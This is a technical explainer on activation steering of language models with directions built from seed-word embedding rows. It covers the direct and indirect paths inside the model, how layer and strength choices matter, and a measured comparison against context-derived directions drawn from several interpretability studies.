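# Word senses, negation and tokenization as sources of error in steering directions built from seed words

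## Seed words, token vectors and steering directions

A language model writes text one token (a word or word piece) at a time. Before each token, it computes a vector, a long list of numbers that determines which token is likely to come next. Steering adds a fixed vector to these numbers while the model runs, which shifts the output towards a topic, tone or behaviour without retraining or a new prompt. The easiest source for the fixed vector is the model itself, which stores one vector for every token in its vocabulary. For example, averaging the stored vectors of a few words that stand for honesty gives a candidate direction for honesty. The chosen words are called seed words, and the result is a seed-word direction. However, the stored vectors belong to spellings, which represent meanings poorly in fairly specific ways.

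### From text to vectors and back

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. A token is a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, often including the space before it. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a matrix called the embedding table, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) defines a token's input vector as that row. The row is the same wherever the token occurs. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model that many steering experiments use, each row holds 1,600 numbers.

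That row is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the text. Every layer computes something and adds it on. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, write the update as

h(i+1) = h(i) + F(i)(h(i))

where h(0) is the table row and F(i) is whatever layer i contributes. Layers can draw on earlier positions, so after a few of them the vector at a word also reflects the words that came before it. At the end a second matrix, the unembedding table, turns the final vector into one score per token. These scores are the logits, and a standard function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities.

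Some models use a single table for both embedding and unembedding (tied), while others learn two (untied), which gives each token two vectors. Among the Llama 3 models that Lee and colleagues examined, the 8B, 11B-Vision and 70B versions are untied. Lee and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens, measured how similar in direction each pair of token vectors was, and compared the pattern between models of the same family. The untied Llama models closely matched their relatives in their unembedding tables but not in their embedding tables. The study did not set out to compare the two tables within one model, but the result suggests that they arrange the same words differently, so a seed-word direction is underspecified unless its source table is stated.

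Steering adds one more term to the stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α is the steering strength. The person steering also picks a layer and a set of positions. The effect of α depends on the lengths of v and h at that layer, so some researchers scale the addition to the length of h.

A row of the embedding table has as many entries as the residual stream, so it can always be added to it. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) gives some reason to think the addition makes sense. It multiplies the hidden state at any layer by the embedding matrix, as if that state were the last one, and so interprets mid-network vectors in terms of tokens. How well an embedding row works in the middle layers has to be tested.

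### Two formulas and a worked example

The simpler recipe is a plain average over n seed words, where e(w) is the table row of word w:

v = (1/n) Σ e(wᵢ)

The more common one subtracts the average of a second list, u₁ to uₘ, which holds either opposites or neutral words:

v = (1/n) Σ e(wᵢ) − (1/m) Σ e(uⱼ)

Suppose a model had rows of only three numbers. All the values below are invented.

| Honesty seeds | Row | Opposing seeds | Row |
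|---|---|---|---|
| honest | (2, 1, 3) | lying | (−1, 1, 3) |
| truthful | (3, 1, 2) | deceitful | (−3, 1, 2) |
| sincere | (1, 1, 4) | false | (−2, 1, 1) |
| average | (2, 1, 3) | average | (−2, 1, 2) |

The plain average is (2, 1, 3) and the difference is (4, 0, 1). The middle number is 1 in all six rows, so it represents something these words share that is unrelated to honesty, perhaps just being English adjectives. Subtraction removes this shared component, which the plain average keeps. If the last number measures formality, then the honesty list is slightly more formal than the other list, and subtraction leaves a 1. Steering with this vector would also push towards formal wording, a quarter as strongly as towards honesty. Real rows have thousands of unlabelled entries, so nobody can spot such a leftover by looking.

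Each seed word has a weight of 1/n in the average, so one badly chosen word in a list of three makes up a third of it. Subtracting the average of an opposing list also introduces that list's errors, with the sign reversed, while subtracting the average of a neutral list removes what words have in common without supplying a second pole.

*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the difference formula as a baseline for its own method. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", it subtracts the mean embedding of the source words (here just "treasury") from the input embedding of "bank", then scales the result to a standard length. When a word spans several tokens, it averages their embeddings. Papers use this formula more often as a baseline than as a proposed method.

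Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean of the differences between paired positive and negative examples is the single vector that moves the negatives onto their positive partners with the least squared error. Their examples are hidden states from whole prompts, but the algebra holds for any paired vectors, so it also applies to subtracting one table row from another. The theorem guarantees only the best fit to the vectors supplied. If the rows of "honest" and "lying" differ in ways unrelated to honesty, the optimal vector contains those differences too.

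### Reading with a direction and writing with it

The same vector v has two uses, reading and writing. Reading means taking the dot product v·h with the hidden state h of some text to score how much of the concept the text contains. Writing means adding αv to the hidden state to change the text the model generates next.

In the toy example, a hidden state of (0, 5, 0) has a large shared component and no honesty component. It scores 5 against the plain average and 0 against the difference. If every text being compared had the same 5 in the middle, the plain average would still rank them correctly, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. But steering with the plain average adds the middle component at every position, even if that component was harmless in scoring.

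More generally, let v = g + e, where g is the wanted part and e is the error. When v is used to read an activation h, the error adds e·h to the result, which does harm only if e·h varies among the texts. When v is used to write, the error adds αe to the activation every time, which does harm only if later layers or the unembedding table respond to it. An error can therefore harm one use and not the other. This follows mathematically for any direction, however it was obtained.

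Measurements on directions taken from whole texts show the same split. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores methods on both detection and steering, using two sizes of the Gemma 2 model. The difference between average hidden states for texts with and without a concept was among the best methods for detection. For steering, prompting the model beat every method that intervenes on hidden states. The detection test includes hard negatives, which are texts that use an ambiguous word in a sense unrelated to the concept, so a direction that confuses senses would lose points. The same direction might lose no points in the steering test, where a judge model rates whether the concept appears, whether the response follows the instruction and whether it is fluent.

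Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested more directly whether the direction that best detects a concept also steers it best. For truthfulness and for sentiment, in three models from different families, they built a continuous range of directions, from the plain difference between the two classes' average hidden states to a version that corrects for how widely examples scatter within each class. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally, so that differences in steering would not simply reflect a stronger push. In all six combinations of concept and model, the best direction for detection differed from the best direction for steering, which was nearer the plain difference. The proposed explanation is that a good detector gives less weight to directions along which examples scatter, which tilts it away from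 the line along which the two classes differ.

A steering vector's effect also depends on the layer where it is added. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in multimodal models, the layer where a concept is easiest to read differs from the layer where adding a vector works best. Steering usually worked best at an earlier layer, before the representation was tied to a particular token, but in one model it worked best at a late layer.

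None of these three studies establishes anything about seed-word directions, which come from table rows. A seed-word direction is a difference of means, like the directions that steered well for Sadeghi and Becker, so it might steer well too, but that is only an expectation. Still, it seems safe to warn that scoring a few example texts with a seed list does not test what adding the resulting direction does.

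### Relatives of the recipe

The most similar method is activation addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. It starts with a pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens. It runs each prompt through the model up to a chosen layer, records the hidden states and subtracts one set from the other. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the hidden states of the user's prompt at the same layer, before the model continues. The method needs no labelled texts or training, only some tuning of the layer and the coefficient.

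With one-word prompts, this seems almost identical to a seed-word direction, except that the layers below the chosen one have already processed the word. Turner and colleagues tested a "weddings" vector in GPT-2-XL, varying the layer at which they took and added it. The vector was already effective at the first layer, improved until layer 6 and then declined. At its best, it brought up weddings in more than 90% of completions, against about 2% without steering. The residual stream at the first layer contains little besides rows of the embedding table, so this is a hint that something very like a seed-word direction can change the topic of a text. However, the experiment covered only one topic in one small, old model, and a topic is an easier target than a trait such as honesty.

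*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LM-Steer, which learns from labelled text instead of seed words. The method replaces each output embedding e with e + εWe, where W is a learned square matrix and ε sets the strength and sign of the steering. The training text consists of comments marked as toxic or not, or sentences rated from negative to positive. Han and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt from the smallest GPT-2 and scored their toxicity from 0 to 1. Steering lowered the score of the most toxic continuation, averaged over the prompts, from 0.527 to 0.296. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, from about 25 to 37, so the text became somewhat less fluent. The labels define what counts as toxic in LM-Steer, whereas a seed list defines it only through the choice of words.

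Most current methods instead use a contextual direction, computed by averaging hidden states over many contrasting prompts. Wang and colleagues describe writing these prompts as manual work that starts over with each concept, and say it is often unclear what to write for a single word. A question can be refused or answered, which gives a natural contrast, whereas "bank" has no such pair of responses. Prompts can also differ in length, grammar or format, and the resulting vector picks up those differences along with the concept. Their automated alternative has a large model generate 500 pairs of clue lists per word pair, then discards about three quarters of them in four rounds of filtering. A seed-word direction takes only a few lookups and a subtraction, so anyone with the model's weights can make one in seconds and swap a word to make another.

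The recipe also has precedent in earlier research. In the 2010s, researchers found that arithmetic on word vectors could recover relations such as analogies, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the idea that concepts are directions inside language models back to similar findings in those vector spaces.

### A row belongs to a spelling

The central difficulty follows directly from how the embedding table works. Each row corresponds to one exact string of characters and is fixed before the model processes any context. The sentence's effect on a word's meaning is computed later, in the model's layers, so a direction built from rows doesn't include it.

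The rows reflect a mixture of meaning and spelling. Lee and colleagues list the nearest neighbours of a random sample of tokens in GPT-2-medium. The neighbours of "police" include "cops", "Officers" and "NYPD", which are related in meaning, while those of "Z" include "zag", "zipper" and "Zip", which are similar in spelling. A seed word could fall anywhere between these cases, and the list of seeds alone is not enough to tell where.

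Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, goes further and argues that fixed word vectors cannot meaningfully represent higher-level concepts such as truthfulness, because a word can be associated with a property that the sentence containing it lacks. Braun supports this with example sentences, not an experiment. If the argument is right, the honesty vector above might make a model write about honesty more often without making it more honest. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) makes a related criticism of earlier concept directions, which relied on pairs of single-token words and on ambiguous representations of tokens.

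The resulting errors have four sources: words with several senses, negation and sarcasm, words the model splits into several tokens, and variants of one word that differ only in a leading space or a capital letter.

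## What happens inside the model when a token direction is added

Once someone adds αv to the residual stream, the vector can change the output in two ways. It remains part of the stream up to the last layer, where the unembedding table converts it into changes in logits. This is the direct path. On the way there, every later layer takes the changed stream as its input and produces a different output from the one it would have produced otherwise. This is the indirect path. For an addition at layer ℓ in a model with L layers, the final hidden state changes by

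Δh(L) = αv + Σ [F(i)(h′(i)) − F(i)(h(i))], with i running from ℓ to L − 1

where h′(i) is the steered state and h(i) the unsteered one. The formula follows exactly from the rule that each layer adds its output to the stream. The first term is the direct path and the sum is the indirect path. After the last layer the sum is empty, so a vector added there acts only on the logits, while a vector added at layer 0 sets off a response in every layer. The two paths can also cancel, if the later layers' outputs shift by something close to −αv.

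### The direct path

A token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's unembedding row. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, the direct path changes the logit of token j, whose unembedding row is u(j), by

Δz(j) = α(u(j) · v)

Adding a direction v to the last hidden state raises the logits of tokens whose unembedding rows point the same way as v and lowers the logits of tokens whose rows point the opposite way. Lee and colleagues reason from this that adding a token's own unembedding row to that state makes the token more likely. Because layers only add to the residual stream, some of the shift may also persist when v is added at an earlier layer.

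The toy honesty example shows the formula at work. Suppose its table is tied and the steering strength is 0.1.

| Token | Row | Logit change from the difference (4, 0, 1) | Logit change from the plain average (2, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | (2, 1, 3) | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| truthful | (3, 1, 2) | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| sincere | (1, 1, 4) | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| lying | (−1, 1, 3) | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| deceitful | (−3, 1, 2) | −1.0 | +0.1 |
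| false | (−2, 1, 1) | −0.7 | 0.0 |

Adding the difference mostly has the intended effect, raising the odds of "truthful" against "deceitful" by a factor of e^2.4, or about 11. But the logit of "lying" hardly falls, because the word's third component is large and the direction still contains some of that component. Adding the plain average raises the logit of "lying" by 0.8, which makes it more likely relative to any word whose logit doesn't change.

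With a tied table, the direct path also favours the seed words themselves. If v is the average of n rows, the logit change for seed word k includes α/n times e(k) · e(k), the squared length of its own row, which is always positive. Adding the direction therefore pushes the model towards printing the seed words in exactly the listed spelling, along with any token whose row is similar, in meaning or in spelling. In an untied model, this term becomes u(k) · e(k), the product of two separately learned vectors, which can be zero or negative. A direction built from the input rows of Llama 3 8B may therefore not promote its own seed words by the direct path. Building it from the unembedding table fixes that, but the first layers of an untied model never receive unembedding rows as input during training, so it is unclear how they would respond.

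The final normalisation complicates the formula. In its common form, it divides the hidden state by r, the root mean square of the state's entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If u*(j) is row j with the gains multiplied in, and r′ is the value of r after the addition, then the direct path gives

new logit = (r/r′) × old logit + (α/r′)(u*(j) · v)

When α is small, r′ is close to r and the simple formula holds up to a rescaling. As α grows, the first term shrinks, so the preceding text has less influence on the next token. The second term approaches a value for each token that is the same at every position. At large α, the model would therefore repeat the same few tokens, however good the direction was.

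### The indirect path

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In attention, every position computes a query, a key and a value from its state. The more closely a position's query matches another position's key, the more of that position's value it receives. The feed-forward part then transforms each position separately. A vector added to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs all at once, so its effect on attention doesn't reduce to a single term (*Don't Lose Focus*, 2026). These changes may not matter equally. For vectors that switch a model's refusals on or off, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that fixing every attention score at what it was without steering reduced steering performance by only 8.83%.

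Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, separated the two paths. They froze the model and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, added at a chosen layer, to improve its answers to maths problems. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where only the direct path exists, the vector closed over half of the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model. The token closest to the vector's direction was "To". Appending "To" to each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, so most of the vector's benefit came from one opening word. In a Llama model the pattern was similar but weaker, and the promoted opening word was "Step".

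The vector trained one layer earlier did better than the last-layer vector. When Sinii and colleagues inserted it after the final layer's attention part, so that only the feed-forward part could respond, over half of the gain remained. When they inserted it after the whole layer, the gain fell to about that of the last-layer vector. The feed-forward part therefore contributed gain beyond what the vector's direct path to the output could supply.

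They also followed vectors from earlier layers through the Qwen model. One layer on, the change in the stream pointed almost the same way for every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its average (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). That similarity then fell, though never below 0.3, and the change was nearly at right angles to the vector trained for the layer it had reached. These vectors were trained for one task, so the numbers don't carry over to seed-word directions, but they show how much later layers can change an early addition.

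The indirect path can overturn the direct path's prediction. Turner and colleagues took a vector for "wedding" from layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, which uses the same token table for input and output, and subtracted a vector for a space. They added the result at strength 4 to the end of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". The five most likely next tokens became "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer", and "wedding" was not among them. These words typically come after "wedding", so the later layers seem to have processed the vector as if "wedding" were the word just written. An input row normally marks the word at the current position, so a seed-word direction added early might well also favor words that follow its seed words. This expectation rests on one prompt and a vector that six layers had already processed.

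### Why the layer and the strength matter

Adding a seed word's embedding row at layer 0 produces a blend of two tokens, which is unusual but similar in kind to the first layer's normal input. By the middle of the model, the states contain a lot of context and have much larger norms. A row added there is therefore small relative to the state, and it has skipped the early layers that usually turn a token into something more abstract.

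Turner and colleagues tested this in their original 2023 work. They took an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector from layer 20 of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers and added it back there at strength 10, which made completions angry. To see how much of the effect came from the tokens alone, they took the difference between the two prompts' embeddings and added that at the same layer and strength. They noticed no completions angrier than the unsteered ones. A difference taken just before layer 2 worked noticeably better, and it improved further when they scaled it up about 2.9 times to match the layer-20 vector's length, but it remained less effective than that vector.

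This result is discouraging for seed-word directions in middle layers, but the test had weaknesses. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Anger" into "Ang" and "er", and "Calm" into "Cal" and "m", so the experiment used the embedding rows of word fragments. Turner and colleagues also rescaled the layer-2 vector but not the embedding vector, which may have been too short. They judged the result by reading samples. A whole-word seed scaled to a matching length could do better.

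Adding the vector earlier avoids the mismatch but harms the model's predictions more. Turner and colleagues had GPT-4 write about the wedding and shipping industries, then measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence while adding a "weddings" vector before each layer in turn. Adding the vector lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences at every layer except layer 0, where the vector is little more than a difference between rows of the embedding table. At layers earlier than about 9, it also raised perplexity on the shipping sentences. At layers 10 to 17, it lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences without affecting the shipping sentences. Since the same kind of vector made the model mention weddings when added at the first layer, the early effect looks more like a push towards the word than an improved model of the topic.

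At strength 10, the anger vector was nearly ten times as long as the state it was added to. Because each layer normalises its input, later layers' outputs don't grow to match, so they can do little to correct an addition of that size. The strength at which the text breaks down varies erratically between vectors. The anger vector still gave readable text at strength 2,000, while another wedding vector ruined the text at 100, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They added their vectors only at the first few positions, which leaves the rest of the prompt fairly intact. Methods that add a vector at every position probably require a more careful choice of strength.

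### How well the direct path predicts steering

If much of the steering effect comes through the direct path, effective steering vectors should point towards the unembedding rows of relevant words. Lee and colleagues looked up the rows nearest to several contextual directions. The words nearest to a layer-14 vector that makes Llama 3 3B favour immediate rewards include "straightforward" and "simple". The layer-26 version, with its sign reversed, is close to "wait", "delay" and "future". Toxicity vectors from GPT-2 are near swear words, but also near "SPONSORED" and "smugglers".

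Lee and colleagues then fitted a linear map between the unembedding tables of two models, using 100,000 tokens, and used it to transfer steering vectors from one model to the other. In most cases the transferred vectors had similar effects to the originals, so the arrangement of words in the unembedding table seems to matter for steering. But the neighbour lists are only examples and do not establish that vectors closer to the right words steer better.

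In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested that link across many concepts. Billa used the logit lens, which unembeds a mid-network activation as if it came from the final layer, and counted how often the top token at each layer was the correct answer to the prompt. The main test covered 24 pairs of single-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with roughly 90 prompts per answer for most pairs. The steering vector was the mean activation on prompts with the target answer minus the mean activation on the others. Billa added this vector to the activations on the other prompts and measured how much the target's probability rose.

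Across five models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-8B, a concept's best logit-lens score predicted how well it could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Billa's explanation is essentially the direct-path formula. If C stands for normalisation followed by unembedding, and d is the steering vector, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

and steering works when C(d) gives the target token a high score. That score by itself correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

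The choice of layer mattered just as much. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens showed no correct answers up to layer 15 in any of five broader groups of prompts, and scores then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. When Billa added a vector meant to turn London into Paris, it changed nothing at layer 13, but at layer 22 the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". A trained classifier could tell the answers apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including those where steering had no effect.

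The headline correlations somewhat overstate how well the logit lens predicts steering, because concepts that score zero mostly don't steer at all and so are easy to predict. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Even and odd numbers are an exception, scoring 0.27 although their steering vector ranks the target token more than 13,000 places down the vocabulary and raises its probability by less than 0.01. The vector for "he" and "she" points at the right word but also has a weak effect, which Billa explains by a starting probability that was already about 0.4. However, the paper gives the rise as 0.012 in one place and 0.151 in another, so it is unclear how weak the effect is.

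For seed words, the bigger limitation is how Billa defines success. A direction passes the test if it raises the probability of one token, so a direction that carried only the word "Paris" and none of its meaning would pass. The vectors also came from whole prompts, not from table rows. The study is good evidence that a direction pointing toward a token helps produce that token, but it doesn't show whether the direction also carries meaning.

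### A vector that works without pointing at its words

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a case that the direct path cannot explain. They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait" or "Hmm". They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained in step-by-step reasoning. A judge model marked where it backtracked in 300 reasoning traces. Ward and colleagues ran these traces through the original Llama, averaged its layer-10 states from about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, and subtracted the overall average.

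Adding the layer-10 vector reliably made the reasoning model backtrack. But projecting it onto the unembedding rows for "wait", "but" and their variants showed no significant push towards those words. Vectors from later layers did point towards them but steered less well. The layer-10 vector caused no backtracking in the original Llama, the model it came from. A simple push on the logits should have shown up in both models, so the difference must lie largely in how the later layers respond.

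The result comes from one model, and Ward and colleagues measured backtracking mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm". Random noise also raised the share of "Wait", though by much less. Even so, one clear counterexample is enough to show that a vector can change behaviour without pointing at words.

Ward and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Billa's, since Billa steered towards particular words and they steered towards a habit of reasoning. A direction made from unembedding rows points towards words, so it should work well for steering towards particular words if it is added at a late enough layer. For it to work on a trait like honesty, the later layers would have to respond to a sum of these rows as they respond to the model's own mid-layer states. The failed anger test gives little reason to expect that, but it doesn't settle the question.

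### Signs that a direction carries form

If a direction carries the form of its seed words more than their meaning, four symptoms are likely in the steered text.

- **The seed word keeps appearing.** With a tied table this follows from the squared-length term, and Wang and colleagues observed something like it with table-row differences, which produced the target word in otherwise confused text. Contextual directions do it too. Billa's Paris vector made Gemma answer a question about England's capital with "Paris, the capital of France is Paris". Since too much strength causes repetition by itself, the symptom is more telling if the seed word still crowds out its synonyms at low strength.

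- **The word appears in the wrong sense.** The direct path raises the logit of "bank" as a string, whether the prompt is about rivers or loans. Once the word is on the page, the model continues with whatever sense fits the surrounding text. This is only an expectation from how the table works.

- **Spelling breaks down.** If a seed word spans several tokens, averaging their rows discards their order, so steering can promote the end of a word where a beginning belongs. A piece that starts several words, or several tools' names, promotes all of them. Turner and colleagues ran into something similar when they tried to make GPT-2-XL write French with a vector from "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is". The model stayed in English and wrote "The 'appelle' is a mare", then moved on to "appell" and "appel".

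- **Unrelated prompts suffer.** The same αv enters the stream whether or not the concept is relevant. Billa measured how far steering shifted next-token probabilities on 50 unrelated prompts. Across 27 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, the shift followed the length of the vector almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A long seed-word direction could therefore do plenty of damage without carrying any more form than a short one, and comparing two seed lists fairly means scaling their directions to the same length first.

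## A measured comparison with directions taken from context

The anger test did not show whether a seed-word direction would steer better at a suitable length and with systematic scoring. AutoLexSteer, a September 2026 preprint by Wang and colleagues, provides a better test. It builds a seed-word direction and a contextual direction for the same pairs of words, scales them to the same length and compares the resulting text.

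### Design

Each test is an attempt to move the model from a source word to a target word, for example from "treasury" to "bank". The 15 targets are common English nouns, some concrete, such as "clinic" and "airport", and others abstract, such as "guilt" and "ambiguity". All have one dominant sense, so the experiment mostly avoids the problem of ambiguous words. Wang and colleagues took candidate source words from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, and used GPT-4o to remove those that were synonyms of the target or too remote from it.

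The baseline is the seed-word direction described earlier, the target's input row minus the source word's.

The contextual direction comes from prompts that ask the model to guess a word from clues, without containing the word itself. For "bank", the clues might be money, finance, teller and account, and for "treasury", money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep both prompts on the same subject, so the difference between their hidden states should come mostly from the clues that distinguish the two words. Wang and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the "treasury" state from the "bank" state, and averaged the differences over about 130 pairs of clue lists.

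They tested both directions on unfinished sentences of three kinds:

- **Openings that suit the target.** For "bank", one is "She needed a place to deposit her paycheck and update her balance at the".
- **Related openings, which suit the source word.** For "treasury", one is "The government moved public reserves to the".
- **Unrelated openings, which suit neither.** One is "She booked a routine vaccine appointment at the local".

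Each target had 50 openings of each kind, 2,250 in all. GPT-4o compared the steered completion with the unsteered one and scored the shift towards the target 0 if there was none, 1 if it was partial and 2 if it was clear and fluent. It was instructed not to reward a completion just for mentioning the target word. This makes the test stricter than Billa's, which measured only the word's probability. For 87% of a sample of 200 completions, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human raters about whether steering had worked at all.

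The second measure is the change in perplexity, the steered completion's perplexity minus the unsteered one's. A good direction should have no effect on unrelated openings, so any rise there is damage.

Wang and colleagues ran the clue-list method on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but give baseline results only for Llama. They set aside a tenth of the openings to choose one layer and one strength per model. For Llama, they chose layer 11 of 32 and a strength of 1.7.

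### Results in Llama

The table gives averages over the 15 targets, with one source word per target.

| Opening | Score, seed-word direction | Score, clue-list direction | Perplexity rise, seed-word direction | Perplexity rise, clue-list direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the target | 0.43 | 1.28 | 2.17 | 0.19 |
| Related | 0.21 | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.13 |
| Unrelated | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.42 | 0.08 |

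The seed-word direction scored about a third as high as the clue-list direction on the first two kinds of opening and did far more damage on all three, raising perplexity nearly 18 times as much on unrelated openings. Even its best result for a single word, 0.60 for "clinic", was well below the clue-list direction's worst, 0.94 for "ambiguity".

Both vectors had the same length, so the link Billa found between length and damage can't explain the difference. A vector made from table rows seems to do more harm at the same length, at least at layer 11. Wang and colleagues did not test a random vector of that length, so it is unclear whether the seed-word direction was worse than a random one.

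The first row of the table is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues kept an opening only if at least three of five sampled completions contained the intended word, so on openings that suit "bank", an unsteered model should already write "bank" most of the time. That leaves little for steering to improve. They give no score for unsteered text in these tests. The related openings are a fairer test because the model would normally write the source word there, so steering has something to change. The clue-list direction often failed on them, scoring only 0.66, but it still did about three times as well as the baseline.

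The seed-word direction goes wrong in one published example, where the opening is "After the crash, the ambulance took him to the nearest", the source word is "hospital" and the target word is "clinic".

| Steering | Completion |
|---|---|
| None | hospital downtown. |
| Seed-word direction | hospital, where the clinic staff attended to him. |
| Clue-list direction | clinic downtown. |

The seed-word direction gets "clinic" into the sentence, but the man still goes to a hospital, even though the direction subtracts the row for "hospital". Two of the other four published examples mix source and target in the same way. In another, the target word appears in the wrong sense. In the last, the target is "airport", but the travellers still go to a train station, as they do without steering. The examples don't show how common each error is.

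### Selectivity

A selective direction changes the text where the source word would have appeared and leaves other text alone. The clue-list direction scored 0.66 on related openings and 0.18 on unrelated ones, so it was fairly selective. The seed-word direction scored 0.21 on related openings and 0.24 on unrelated ones. It moved the text towards "bank" no more often in a sentence about public reserves than in one about a vaccine appointment.

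This result is worse than one would expect from simply adding a fixed amount to the logit of "bank". By the direct-path formula, that addition multiplies the word's odds by the same factor in every context. "Bank" is already plausible after "moved public reserves to the" and unlikely after "vaccine appointment at the local", so the same addition should produce it more often after the first opening. Even a direction insensitive to context should therefore have scored higher on related openings.

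There are two likely reasons why it didn't. Both scores may be close to what the judge gives text that steering has barely changed. In a separate test on refusal and honesty, unsteered answers to unrelated prompts scored 0.08 and 0.12. Or damage may have lowered the scores, since the judge also considers fluency and perplexity rose more on related openings than on unrelated ones. The scores don't show which explanation is right. The perplexity figures are clearer, because a rise of 1.42 on sentences unrelated to either word means the direction changed text it should not have affected.

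The seed-word direction scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower on related openings than on unrelated ones for all 15 targets, which is oddly regular. If the judge scored one completion for each of about 45 openings, chance alone should make that gap vary by roughly 0.08 between targets. Wang and colleagues report no error bars, and their description of the scoring doesn't explain the regularity. The much larger differences between the two methods don't depend on these small gaps, but they come from the same set of scores, so an independent replication would be valuable.

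### More source words

Wang and colleagues also averaged over five source words per target. The source words for "bank" were "treasury", "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund". On openings that suit the target, the clue-list score rose from 1.28 to 1.46, while the seed-word score rose from 0.43 to 0.47 and its perplexity penalty grew from 2.17 to 2.35. The clue-list direction scored 0.59 and the seed-word direction 0.16 on openings that suit related words left out of the average, such as "vault".

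The geometry of the embedding table suggests why the extra words helped the baseline so little. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the cosine similarity between token rows in dozens of models. In Llama 2 7B, an older relative of the model tested here, the mean plus two standard deviations was only about 0.06, so most rows are nearly at right angles to each other. If the target's row and the rows of m source words all had the same length and were exactly at right angles, the cosine similarity between the seed-word direction v and the target's row e(t) would be

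cos(v, e(t)) = 1/√(1 + 1/m)

With one source word, the direction's similarity to the target's row is 0.71, and its similarity to the source word's row is −0.71. With five, the similarity to the target's row rises to 0.91, while the similarity to each source word's row weakens to −0.18. These numbers are rough because related words are somewhat more similar than the calculation assumes. But they show that as source words are added, the direction becomes mostly the target's own row, including whatever that row contains besides meaning.

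Wang and colleagues always used a single target word, which limits how far the result applies to ordinary seed lists. A list for honesty would normally include several words on the wanted side, such as "honest", "truthful" and "sincere", and averaging them might cancel out some of their individual errors.

### Was the comparison fair?

The seed-word direction was tested at a layer and strength chosen for the direction taken from context, and layer 11 is unfavourable for table rows. Wang and colleagues report in a footnote that they also tried tuning the layer and strength separately for the seed-word direction, but steering was poor at every setting and they found no clear optimum. That answers much of the objection. However, they don't give the scores or the range of settings they tried, so it is hard to judge how thorough the search was, particularly in the first few layers.

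The paper also reports its settings inconsistently. The main text gives layer 11 and strength 1.7 for Llama, but the appendix puts the best results at layer 9 and strength 2.0. The stated search raised the strength in steps of 0.5, which would not have included 1.7. These differences are too small to explain a threefold gap in scores, but they make the experiment harder to reproduce.

The choice of table may matter more. Neither model shares weights between its input and unembedding tables. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) gives Llama-3.1-8B as an example of such a model, and the configuration file for Qwen-2.5-7B on Hugging Face turns sharing off. The baseline is built from input rows, so it may get little help from the direct path. A baseline built from unembedding rows might have produced the target word more often, but it wouldn't necessarily have scored higher with this judge,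 which looks for a shift in meaning.

### What caused the difference?

Wang and colleagues attribute the baseline's poor results to its origin in the embedding table, which identifies tokens but lacks the concepts that form in the middle layers. Their results and the anger test both fit this explanation, but the two directions also differ in other ways. The clue-list direction averages over about 130 pairs of prompts, whereas the baseline subtracts one row of the table from another. GPT-4o also generated the clues for the clue-list direction and filtered out bad ones.

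Another of their experiments roughly shows how much the filtering contributed. Before building a direction, they discard pairs of clue lists that a simple classifier can't tell apart using the model's hidden states. Without this step, the clue-list score on openings that suit the target fell from 1.28 to 0.84, and the perplexity rise grew from 0.19 to 0.34. Careful filtering therefore explains a good part of the advantage in steering. But even the less carefully filtered direction scored about twice as high as the seed-word direction, with less than a sixth of the damage, so most of the difference in damage probably comes from something else, such as the layer the vectors come from.

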